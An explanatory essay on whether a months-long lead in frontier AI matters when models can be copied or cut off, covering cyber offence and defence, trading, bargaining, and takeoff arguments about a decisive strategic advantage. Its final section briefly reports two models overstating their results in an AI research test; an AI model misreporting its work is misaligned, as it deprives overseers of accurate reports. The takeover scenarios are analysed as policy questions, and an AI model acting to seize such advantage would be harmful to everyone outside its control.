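# Does a few months' lead in frontier AI matter when models can be copied or cut off?

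## What a lead in frontier AI is, and how it can be copied or cut off

On June 12, 2026, the United States government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most capable AI models. Anthropic announced the same day that it was turning both models off for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

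The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, to its paying subscribers. On June 16 it let anyone download the whole model, under a licence that permits nearly any use, as Willison reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). GLM-5.2 was weaker than the two models that had just become unavailable, but close to some still on sale. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, Z.ai's own page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists it at 81 points against 85 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had announced only at the end of May.

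According to *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, an essay written that month, some Europeans concluded from the two events that Europe should build its own AI, even if that means giving up the best. They reasoned that Washington can switch off the best models overnight and that the followers are only months behind, so "what is a few months?" The essay argues that a few months are decisive in some fields. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, but the disagreement continues.

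### Who holds the weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and translate contracts.

An AI developer produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the long computation that sets these weights. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights in a file of 1.51 terabytes. Copying a finished file costs next to nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

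A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Users send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a partner runs, and they receive answers without getting a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* lists several grades of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training code and data. The only difference among these grades that matters much for who can take a model away is whether the weights are public.

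*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, repair safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it permanently loses these powers over other people's copies. Many users like this because no provider can alter or retire the copy they run.

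Few people have a machine that can run a file of that size. Willison tried GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to companies hosting models, and found nine of them offering it. So users of open-weight models usually depend on someone else's computers too, but if one host drops GLM-5.2, eight others still have the file. Nobody can download the next version unless it is released, and Z.ai or the Chinese government may decide to keep it closed.

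### What "months ahead" measures

A lead is the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it, and the same gap is called the rival's lag.

The length of a lead depends on the task. AISI measured the lead of closed models by finding earlier ones that performed about as well as GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 had about the same success rate as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which is a lag of four months. On simulated company networks, where a model has to chain dozens of steps into a complete break-in, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which is a lag of nearly seven months.

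It also depends on release dates, and a developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it. The method can show when an open-weight model reached February's level, but not when one will reach June's. AISI gives a similar warning about its own result, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

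A lead in months also doesn't measure how much better the leader's model is. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score. That gap is equivalent to two points a month. If progress doubled in speed and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points.

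The lead in capability could widen far more if AI speeds up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race, uses a capability scale from 0, an AI that can automate programming, to 1, an AI that outdoes top human experts. With the same computing power, research at the top of the scale goes ten times as fast as at the bottom. A developer at full speed needs 18 months to cross the scale, about 15 for the first half and 3 for the second. If a rival starts on the same path three months later, the leader is ahead by about 4 percent of the scale at that point, by the paper's equations. When the leader reaches the top, the rival is only halfway up, so the gap in capability has grown roughly twelvefold while the lead is still three months. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption of the model, and nobody has measured it.

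Popular rankings can understate the capability gap, because two models can be close on everyday questions and far apart on hard ones. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, gives the best American model of March 2026 a rating of 1,503 on Arena and the best Chinese one 1,464. Arena's ratings come from people who compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that the leader's answer wins about 56 times in 100. The Next Web calls this a lead of less than three percentage points, apparently by dividing one rating by the other, but that ratio means little on a scale with no natural zero. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a harder test from July 2026, in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed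 to run code of its choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

A country that leads in building models can also trail in using them. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States 21st in adoption, with 31.3 percent of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 70.1 percent. The developer with the best model doesn't get all the users, either. Akimitsu, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that the use of frontier models is spread across a dozen providers, too widely for American antitrust agencies to call the market highly concentrated.

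The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, at less than 4 percent of what the American company Nvidia will supply. That comparison overstates the Chinese shortage, since Chinese developers also use foreign chips, some of them smuggled. Diminishing returns could explain part of why such a large advantage in chips gives a lead of only months in models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, four times the computing power for research only doubles the pace of progress, so twenty-five times the computing power would give five times the pace.

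### Leader, rival and dependent

Whether a lead is good news depends on whether one is the leader, a rival or a dependent. The leader is the developer with the best model at a given date, or the country that hosts it. In 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading country is the United States. A rival is a developer or country that competes with the leader from some months behind, such as Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba or China. A dependent is a country or firm that relies on a model somebody else controls. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer" states, in practice the United States and China, and "dependent" states, meaning everyone else. It helps to separate the two producers when judging a lead, because China wants to shorten the lead that the United States wants to extend. A dependent has less stake in who is ahead than in keeping access to the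 best model on acceptable terms.

Most of the world is in that position. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found in 2025 that only seven countries had a model among the top 200. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), written with Africa in mind, calls the American lead "a window, not a permanent condition", but adds that while it lasts, the strongest tools are "built, owned, and rationed in the United States". Roles can change within a day, as they did on June 12, when Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the leader's models they had helped make. An American start-up that builds on GLM-5.2 depends on a Chinese company for its next upgrade.

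How much a lag harms users who depend on someone else's model varies with the kind of work. Much work has a fixed standard. A競 competitor's better model does not make a translated contract any less accurate, for example. In adversarial work, the result depends on being better than an opponent, so a model that was good enough last month can lose this month because the opponent has a better one. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* lists cyber security, military and intelligence work, and financial markets as adversarial settings. Some tasks within these fields are less demanding. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. A lag matters more when defenders must find a flaw before an attacker does.

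### How copying and cutoffs pull apart

A rival can copy a leading model's abilities in several ways. It can redo the research for much less money. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. The rival can also train its own model on the stronger model's outputs (distillation), or steal the weights, although no theft had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Copying alone can't take a rival past the leader, because it only reproduces what somebody has already achieved, but it is enough to shorten the lead. If the rival then publishes its weights, everyone else, including criminals, catches up to the same point.

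A cutoff occurs when a developer or government withdraws access to a model, and it sets back those who depend on that model. On June 11, a Japanese bank with a Fable 5 account could have used the best public model. Two days later, it would have had to use the best model still available to it. The gap between the two was small in June because Anthropic's older models and those of its American competitors stayed available. If those had been withdrawn too, the bank would have had to use something like GLM-5.2, which *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* places five or six months behind Fable and Mythos. A rival that never relied on the withdrawn model loses nothing, unless it was learning from that model's outputs.

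Copying and cutoffs together can leave an ally of the leader worse off than the leader's adversary. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a state that loses access to frontier models for its own defence while its attackers can still use models nearly as good, through open weights or ordinary commercial accounts. But copying also makes a cutoff less harmful, because customers who lose access can turn to the rival's open-weight model, among other options. A government that uses cutoffs also gives its customers abroad a reason to prefer a supplier that cannot cut them off, even if that supplier's models are somewhat worse.

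### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much a few months matter. Some think they can settle a contest with an adversary, because the side with the better model for half a year can fix the security holes in its own systems, or exploit those in the other side's, before the other side can respond. Others care more about how the leader uses the time. If AI accelerates AI research, a short lead can grow until no rival can catch up, so today's gap is a poor guide to the future one. A third group thinks the gap is small enough to tolerate, because most work has a fixed standard that last winter's models already meet. They also consider weights that anyone can download safer to rely on than a service that a foreign government can cut off in an evening.

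Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how long the lead is, both in hacking and on general tests, and how long a rival needs to copy a level of capability once the leader has shown it. If copying takes weeks, a lead has little time to compound. It also matters how fast institutions can put a better model to work. Being six months ahead does little for a software company that needs a year to change how it fixes flaws, or for an army that needs five years to make a purchase. The experience of June 2026 is also relevant. It favours the people who would absorb the gap if Fable 5's customers switched to another model and barely noticed, but if their work stopped or got much worse, a few months were worth more than those people suppose.

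## The view that a few months are decisive against an adversary

Mikołaj Barczentewicz wrote *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* to argue against Europeans who thought the gap was tolerable, though he largely accepts their estimate of its size. He had tried GLM-5.2 on coding and expected it to manage most of what he asks of American models, with more guidance. A month earlier, in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Barczentewicz (2026) had still described the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives as widening. His June argument doesn't require a wide gap, because it is about how even a narrow one affects a contest.

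The argument depends on a distinction between absolute and relative value. In work with a fixed standard, a model has absolute value because it is worth what it gets done, whatever models other people have. In adversarial work, much of its value is relative, which means it comes from beating the opponent's model and disappears when the opponent gets an equal one.

Barczentewicz's main example is computer security. A defender has to secure a large, complicated system whose users keep taking insecure shortcuts, while an attacker needs to find only one hole. AI helps both sides search for holes, so he expects attackers to keep their advantage if both sides have similar models. Defenders may gain the advantage only if their tools are much better than the attackers'. Anthropic tried to give them better tools through Project Glasswing, which offered selected partners early access to Mythos Preview.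 Attackers will be able to find the same flaws once the trailing models catch up, which Barczentewicz thought might happen before the end of 2026, so defenders have until then to fix them. If the attacker has the better model, the defender cannot see the holes that the attacker is using during those months.

He concludes that Europe must not lose access to the best models. He proposes building data centres that American companies come to rely on, so that a cutoff would also hurt customers in the United States.

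### A hundred flaws

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 100 unknown flaws. The newer model finds 80 of them, and the older model finds 40 of those 80. The defender fixes every flaw its model finds before the attacker starts searching.

In this example, the older model finds 40 flaws, and the newer one finds those and 40 more. If the defender has the newer model and the attacker the older one, the defender fixes every flaw the attacker could have found. If they swap models, the attacker finds 80 flaws and the defender fixes only 40, which leaves 40 open. A defender with the older model is therefore safe while the attacker has it too, but is exposed in 40 places once the attacker upgrades.

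The defender also ends up with no open flaws when both sides have the newer model, if the flaws are fixed before the attacker looks for them. A lead gives the defender time to make those fixes. If both sides get the newer model at the same time, all 80 flaws are open until somebody fixes them.

The example assumes that the newer model finds everything the older one does, and that every fix is installed in time. Suppose instead that the newer model's 80 finds include only 32 of the older model's 40, the overlap expected by chance alone, and that users have installed only half the fixes when the attack comes.

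| Assumptions | Flaws open if the defender has the newer model | Flaws open if the attacker has the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap, every fix installed | 0 | 40 |
| 32 of 40 overlap, every fix installed | 8 | 48 |
| Complete overlap, half the fixes installed | 20 | 60 |
| 32 of 40 overlap, half the fixes installed | 24 | 64 |

The columns always differ by 40, the number of extra flaws the newer model finds. But under either change, the defender no longer has zero open flaws. If an attacker needs only one flaw, 24 open flaws let them in just as 64 do, and the defender's lead has achieved nothing.

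Most flaws don't give an attacker access, though, which supports the argument. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 898 known flaws and two hours on each to turn it into a working attack. With standard protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157. The researchers then switched the protections on for those 157, and 45 attacks still worked, or 5 percent of the 898. GPT-5.4, a weaker model, went from 54 successes to 3, or about 0.3 percent.

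Suppose each open flaw gives the attacker an independent chance of getting in, equal to the model's success rate. On the assumptions in the table's last row, an attacker with the newer model and Mythos Preview's success rate has 64 flaws to try and a 96 percent chance that at least one works. An attacker with the older model and GPT-5.4's rate has 24 flaws to try and an 8 percent chance. These figures are illustrative, because a real attacker can spend more than two hours on a flaw, but they show that a lead helps an attacker both find flaws and exploit them.

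The protection lasts until the attacker gets the newer model too. If users have installed half the fixes by then, 40 of the 80 flaws are still open and the attacker's chance is 87 percent. If they have installed nine-tenths, the chance is 34 percent. The value of a few months to a defender therefore depends mostly on how many fixes users install in that time.

### How far real finds overlap

In Wang and colleagues' test, five weaker models together turned 61 flaws into attacks, and at least one of the two strongest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did the same with 57 of them. Mythos Preview succeeded on only 91 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 turned into attacks. A defender with a clearly better model would therefore cover nearly everything a weaker attacker can do, but one with a roughly equal model would miss about a quarter.

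Those models already had the locations of the flaws. When models have to find flaws themselves, a single search misses many. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) pooled two searches by each of 24 set-ups and confirmed 265 security flaws. The best set-up, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them. A single search typically found between 68 and 91 percent of the flaws that the same model found in two. An attacker using the same model as the defender can therefore find flaws that the defender missed. The defender can reduce this risk by searching repeatedly and with several models.

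Different models tend to find the same flaws easily. *PROBE* (2026) reports an 87 percent chance that another model also found a bug if GPT-5.6 Luna found it in all nine of its runs, and a 5 percent chance if Luna never found it. On Simon Willison's blog (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau says the Linux kernel's security list now gets daily duplicates, where two people report the same bug, which had never happened before. In the oss-security mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley says he is tempted to treat any flaw found with AI as one that others can easily find.

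This helps defenders who search first, but only against attackers who also rely on AI. In *PROBE*, the findings from one run of Luna matched those from another run about six times as well as they matched the bugs that human maintainers had fixed, so a skilled human attacker may look in places that no model searches.

The example assumed that an older or cheaper model can find half the flaws a newer one finds, but the actual share is less clear. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten cheap models look for 95 flaws that an AI system had already discovered. The best model found 65. But the researchers told the models which files to look in, and their company, AISLE, built the system that originally found the flaws. In *Needles and haystacks*, a test by Semgrep, another security company, existing models could not reliably find a flaw that Mythos had found, even when shown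 the function containing it, unless the prompt described precisely how the flaw worked. Pointing a model to the right place removes much of the difficulty, so 65 of 95 is probably too high for an attacker who doesn't know where to look.

Companies are also limited in how fast they can install fixes. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repairs as a queue. If vulnerabilities are found faster than staff can deal with them, the backlog grows, and overloaded staff also get worse at picking out the urgent ones. A better AI model then adds to the backlog without getting many more vulnerabilities fixed.

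### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

A month before Barczentewicz's essay, Anthropic's policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) applied similar reasoning to states. It considers what would have happened if a Chinese developer had reached Mythos Preview's level before an American one. The Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and chains them together by itself, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

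In the example, the attacker has the newer model. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects most of the paper but grants that this point has some validity. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a developer to share such a capability with the government first. Ding adds that the rules are vague about whom they cover, and he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

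The scenario also assumes that the Chinese developer would have kept its model closed. Anthropic complains in the same paper that Chinese developers often publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities, though it sees them moving away from this. If the developer had published the weights, American defenders could have downloaded the model on the same day as everyone else, and China would have had no head start.

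The paper says the United States currently leads by "at least several months" and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its good scenario for 2028, the United States has that longer lead, and China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", and democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI". Anthropic therefore appears to think a lead of about today's size is worth very little, which is hard to reconcile with Barczentewicz's claim that a few months are decisive.

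Part of the answer is that China also adopts AI faster in the bad scenario, so it gets more out of slightly weaker models. The rest may be that an attacker can use a flaw the day it finds one, while a defender has to wait for users to install fixes. If users take a year to install most fixes, a defender with a four-month lead is still badly exposed when the attacker catches up, while one with an 18-month lead has very few flaws left open. A few months' lead could therefore be long enough for an attacker to do great damage but too short for a defender to prepare, in which case the main benefit of America's present lead is that it keeps China from having one.

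Some defenders work faster than that. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If most software makers could do the same and get the fixes to their users, a lead of several months would be useful for defence too.

Anthropic has a financial interest in this view because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. In its paper, the company asks for tighter controls on chips, measures against distillation, and government support for exporting American AI, all of which would hold back its competitors or enlarge its market. It published the paper while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip exports, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out.

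These interests could bias Anthropic's view of a short lead in either direction. A company selling the best model gains if customers believe that being a few months behind is ruinous, while one lobbying for export controls gains if lawmakers believe the current lead is too short. AISI also recorded the jump in hacking ability behind the Mythos scenario, so the evidence for that jump doesn't come only from Anthropic.

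### Markets, bargaining and intelligence

Barczentewicz extends his claim to military work, intelligence and financial markets in one sentence, without examples. The evidence on markets only partly supports the claim.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, then simulated trading on the answers. They measured the results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates. Before trading costs, the ratio was 2.97 using GPT-4's answers, compared with 1.66 using those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

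GPT-4's simulated score also fell over time, from 6.54 at the end of 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, so the 2021 figure estimates how well it would have done for the only trader who had it. The decline fits the idea that a model's value depends on how few other traders have one like it, since prices adjust sooner when more traders understand the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this evidence suggestive. Wider use of such models can't be the whole explanation, because the score had already dropped to 3.68 in 2022, when hardly anyone was trading with them.

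Hedge funds show a similar pattern over a longer period, mostly with older kinds of AI. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Chen, Sialm and Xu, which found that before 2017, funds using AI to pick trades beat other funds by about half a percentage point a month. Since then, funds using AI have had no measurable advantage, including those that adopted it early.

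More recent tests give less reason to think a newer general-purpose model wins at trading. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models on live markets and found that the top models in Arena's ranking were not the best traders. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-sized models through 91 simulated trading periods. None showed significant skill after Wang subtracted what the market and common investment styles would have earned. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, which is large compared with the 8.7 points between the best and worst models in the 2026 market. A frontier model might do better, but Wang did not test one.

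The claim about markets may seem plausible because tiny leads do decide some trades. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) describes contests on the London Stock Exchange that last 79 microseconds on average, in which the faster firm gets the trade and the slower one gets nothing. But the comparison with AI is only an analogy. Those firms have spotted the same opportunity and are competing on speed, whereas a firm using a model that is a few months newer may judge a company better without winning every trade.

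Bargaining is a closer test, because two models face each other directly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, at a median price of $12. Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, got $2.68 more than the small Haiku 4.5 when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The people Haiku represented rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the two swapped roles.

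Both tests pit a large model against a small one from the same company, so neither measures the effect of a few months' lead. They do show that the better model tends to win and that the loser may not notice. Having the weaker model cost a few dollars per item in Project Deal and cost the seller about $251 in the supply-chain test. In the consumer purchases simulated in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with the weaker model paid roughly 2 percent more. Such losses add up, but they stop once the loser gets an equal model. A lead is therefore decisive only if it lets one side do lasting damage before the other catches up.

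A short lead can bring lasting gains in intelligence work, much of which is hacking. If an agency copies a rival's files through an unknown flaw, fixing the flaw later won't undo the theft. The evidence from computer security applies fairly directly to hacking, but for other intelligence tasks, such as working out what a rival government intends, the claim rests on analogy. In military work, the value of a few months depends on how soon armed forces can field a new capability. Anthropic estimates that this takes weeks, while Ding expects it to take far longer.

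### Uses without an opponent, and leads that nobody uses

The simplest objection is that most people use AI for things that aren't contests. Barczentewicz agrees that many public and private tasks don't need the best model. He runs small open-weight Qwen models in his own legal research system, and keeps frontier models for coding and for checking the small models' work. He adds that a cheap model can end up expensive once the expert time needed to get good results from it is counted. Lagging therefore costs something even without an opponent, but the expense grows gradually with the gap and causes no permanent loss.

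A hospital that uses AI only to write up patient notes is still in a contest with criminals who search its software for holes. But the hospital doesn't need the best model itself if the companies that make its software have it and send out fixes. This weakens the case for giving every country access, at least for widely shared software. If Firefox's developers use Mythos Preview to fix a flaw, users in Portugal get the fix too. The case is stronger for software that only one government or company runs, because nobody abroad is likely to search it for flaws for that government or company.

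A lead also doesn't help those who don't act on it. In the example, if a defender finds 80 flaws but installs no fixes, an attacker with the older model can still use all 40 flaws it finds, just as if the defender had no model. Governments can waste a lead too. Project Glasswing's defenders had begun repairs with a model that attackers lacked, but Barczentewicz says the American shutdown order soon disrupted their work. He argues that the European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would have a similar effect by Europe's own choice, because its strictest rules would exclude American-owned providers from defence and intelligence work, where he thinks Europe most needs the best models.

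## The view that a short lead can grow into a lasting one

In computer security, a defender's head start ends when attackers get an equally good model. But a lead in AI development might keep growing, because the leader can use its best model to help build the next one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a short lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder may choose not to use it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, but it did not try to rule the world.

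### The lead and the time needed to pull away

Bostrom compares the lead with the time a project needs to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person. He calls this transition the takeoff. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, so a lead of a month is plenty. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dominate.

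In a takeoff of medium length, whether a short lead lasts depends largely on how the speed changes along the way. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. After nine slow months, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and it needs only three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 12, three months before the rival enters the fast stretch. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, Katja Grace concludes that a project starting just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader finishes.

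A four-month lead would also be enough in this example, since the leader would finish a month before the rival entered the fast stretch. But if the fast stretch took a year, the rival would be eight months into it when the leader finished. A few months' lead is therefore decisive only if the fast stretch is about as short as the lead.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objects in Grace's post that new technologies usually spread before their inventors can dominate anyone. Inventors tend to earn more by selling a technology than by hoarding it, and a small group that hoards one still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. But AI budgets have grown since 2014. Scott Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America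 Lose The Race With China* that companies like Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A project with 100 billion dollars would need to become only about 100 times as productive to reach the same output.

### From thirty years to four months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the leader has more to work with than any single rival, because it can use everything others publish as well as the discoveries it keeps secret. On his view, it therefore doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world.

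Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's forecast that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times, should have the same effect. Even without a sudden jump in AI, he puts the chance that one project gets the ability to take over at 30 percent or more.

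The lower end of Kokotajlo's range is about four months, close to the lead that American models had in 2026. But a four-month lead equals a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution only if progress is 90 times as fast as it was then. He also equates a hypothetical six-month lead with one of 15 to 150 years. At the speeds he starts from, it would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of his 30-year standard.

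Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of months could matter in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, because AI scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

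He says that "mere months" could be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. One side might then have superhuman AI hackers while the other still had human-level ones. His claim therefore depends on the same condition as Bostrom's example.

### What a four-month delay is worth

A simple model shows how a lead can become more valuable without getting longer. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does four months later, however fast the leader moves. The delay stays the same, but the gap in capability is the delay multiplied by the speed of progress, so it widens as progress speeds up.

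At the early-2026 pace of 2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival four months behind the leader trails by 8 points. If progress were five times faster, the leader would gain 10 points a month, and the same delay would leave the rival 40 points behind. At the early-2026 pace, a rival would have to be 20 months behind to trail by that much.

The table shows how the gap opens after the leader speeds up. Zero is the leader's level at the moment of the change.

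| Months after the speed-up | Leader's level | Rival's level | Gap in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −4 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 4 |

The gap stops growing after four months, when the rival starts copying the faster progress. If the leader later slows to 2 points a month, the gap shrinks back to 8 points over the next four months. A leader whose rival copies everything can therefore gain a lasting advantage only by doing something irreversible while the gap is wide.

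In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time in his original argument. He compares two rival projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Kokotajlo also realised that a lead in time can shrink when progress speeds up. Suppose the leader has 40 secret ideas and the rival picks up 10 new ideas a month, mostly from public research. The rival needs four months to reach the leader's present level. If public research then becomes five times as fast, the rival picks up 50 ideas a month. Even if the leader has 60 secret ideas by then, the rival needs only 1.2 months. He concludes that a leader that contributes only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep its lead. He still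 thinks a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage.

Computing power also limits how far progress can speed up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo later founded, modelled what would happen if AI made the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. In the model, progress became only 25 times as fast, because the workers needed chips to test their ideas. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal 100 months (just over eight years) of today's progress. That is a large gap, but much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner describes in the Gulf War, though years of AI progress and years of military progress may not be comparable.

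### If the leader stops releasing its best models

The rival in the table can see everything the leader has, so it can copy all of it. Suppose instead that the leader uses each new model privately for six months before releasing it, and the rival still needs four months after the release to copy it. The lead is then ten months, or 100 points at 10 points a month.

The lead can keep growing if the leader stops releasing models. By month four, the rival has copied the last public model and must rely on its own research. If that research adds 2 points a month while the leader gains 10, the leader is at 120 points after a year and the rival is at 16. The leader passed 16 points in the second month, so its lead has grown from four months to more than ten.

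This result assumes that the rival's research stays slow, but the rival can use the model it copied to speed up its research. If that works as well for the rival as it did for the leader, the rival follows the same path four months later, and secrecy gains the leader nothing. To extend its lead, the leader also has to be better at research, for instance by having more chips.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, but many companies share the American chips. If China put most of its chips into one project, that project could have 10 percent of the world's supply, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the largest American project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that four times the computing power doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, an American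 project with twice as many chips as the Chinese one would work about 1.4 times as fast, and a year of complete secrecy would add roughly five months to its lead.

Complete secrecy is also hard to maintain. The AI Futures Project points out that companies learn each other's methods by reading papers, questioning released models and hiring each other's researchers. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but smugglers took out blueprints and skilled people. Kokotajlo replies that a company can guard its secrets better than an economy can, and that the Soviet Union built its atomic bomb four years after the United States despite having spies in the American project. He expects the leading companies to "go quiet" and live on money from investors or governments. Their customers would be left with older models, much as they would after a cutoff.

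### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the practical work of research. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (November 30, 2026), AI agents write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI expects that automation could speed up progress, but it also sees reasons progress might slow down.

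OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In June, Anthropic said that people made less than a tenth of the decisions about direction in its research, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

Models are much weaker at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether a model can match an invention it has never seen. The researchers chose a recent training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes, and asked models to find something equally good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing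 time. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

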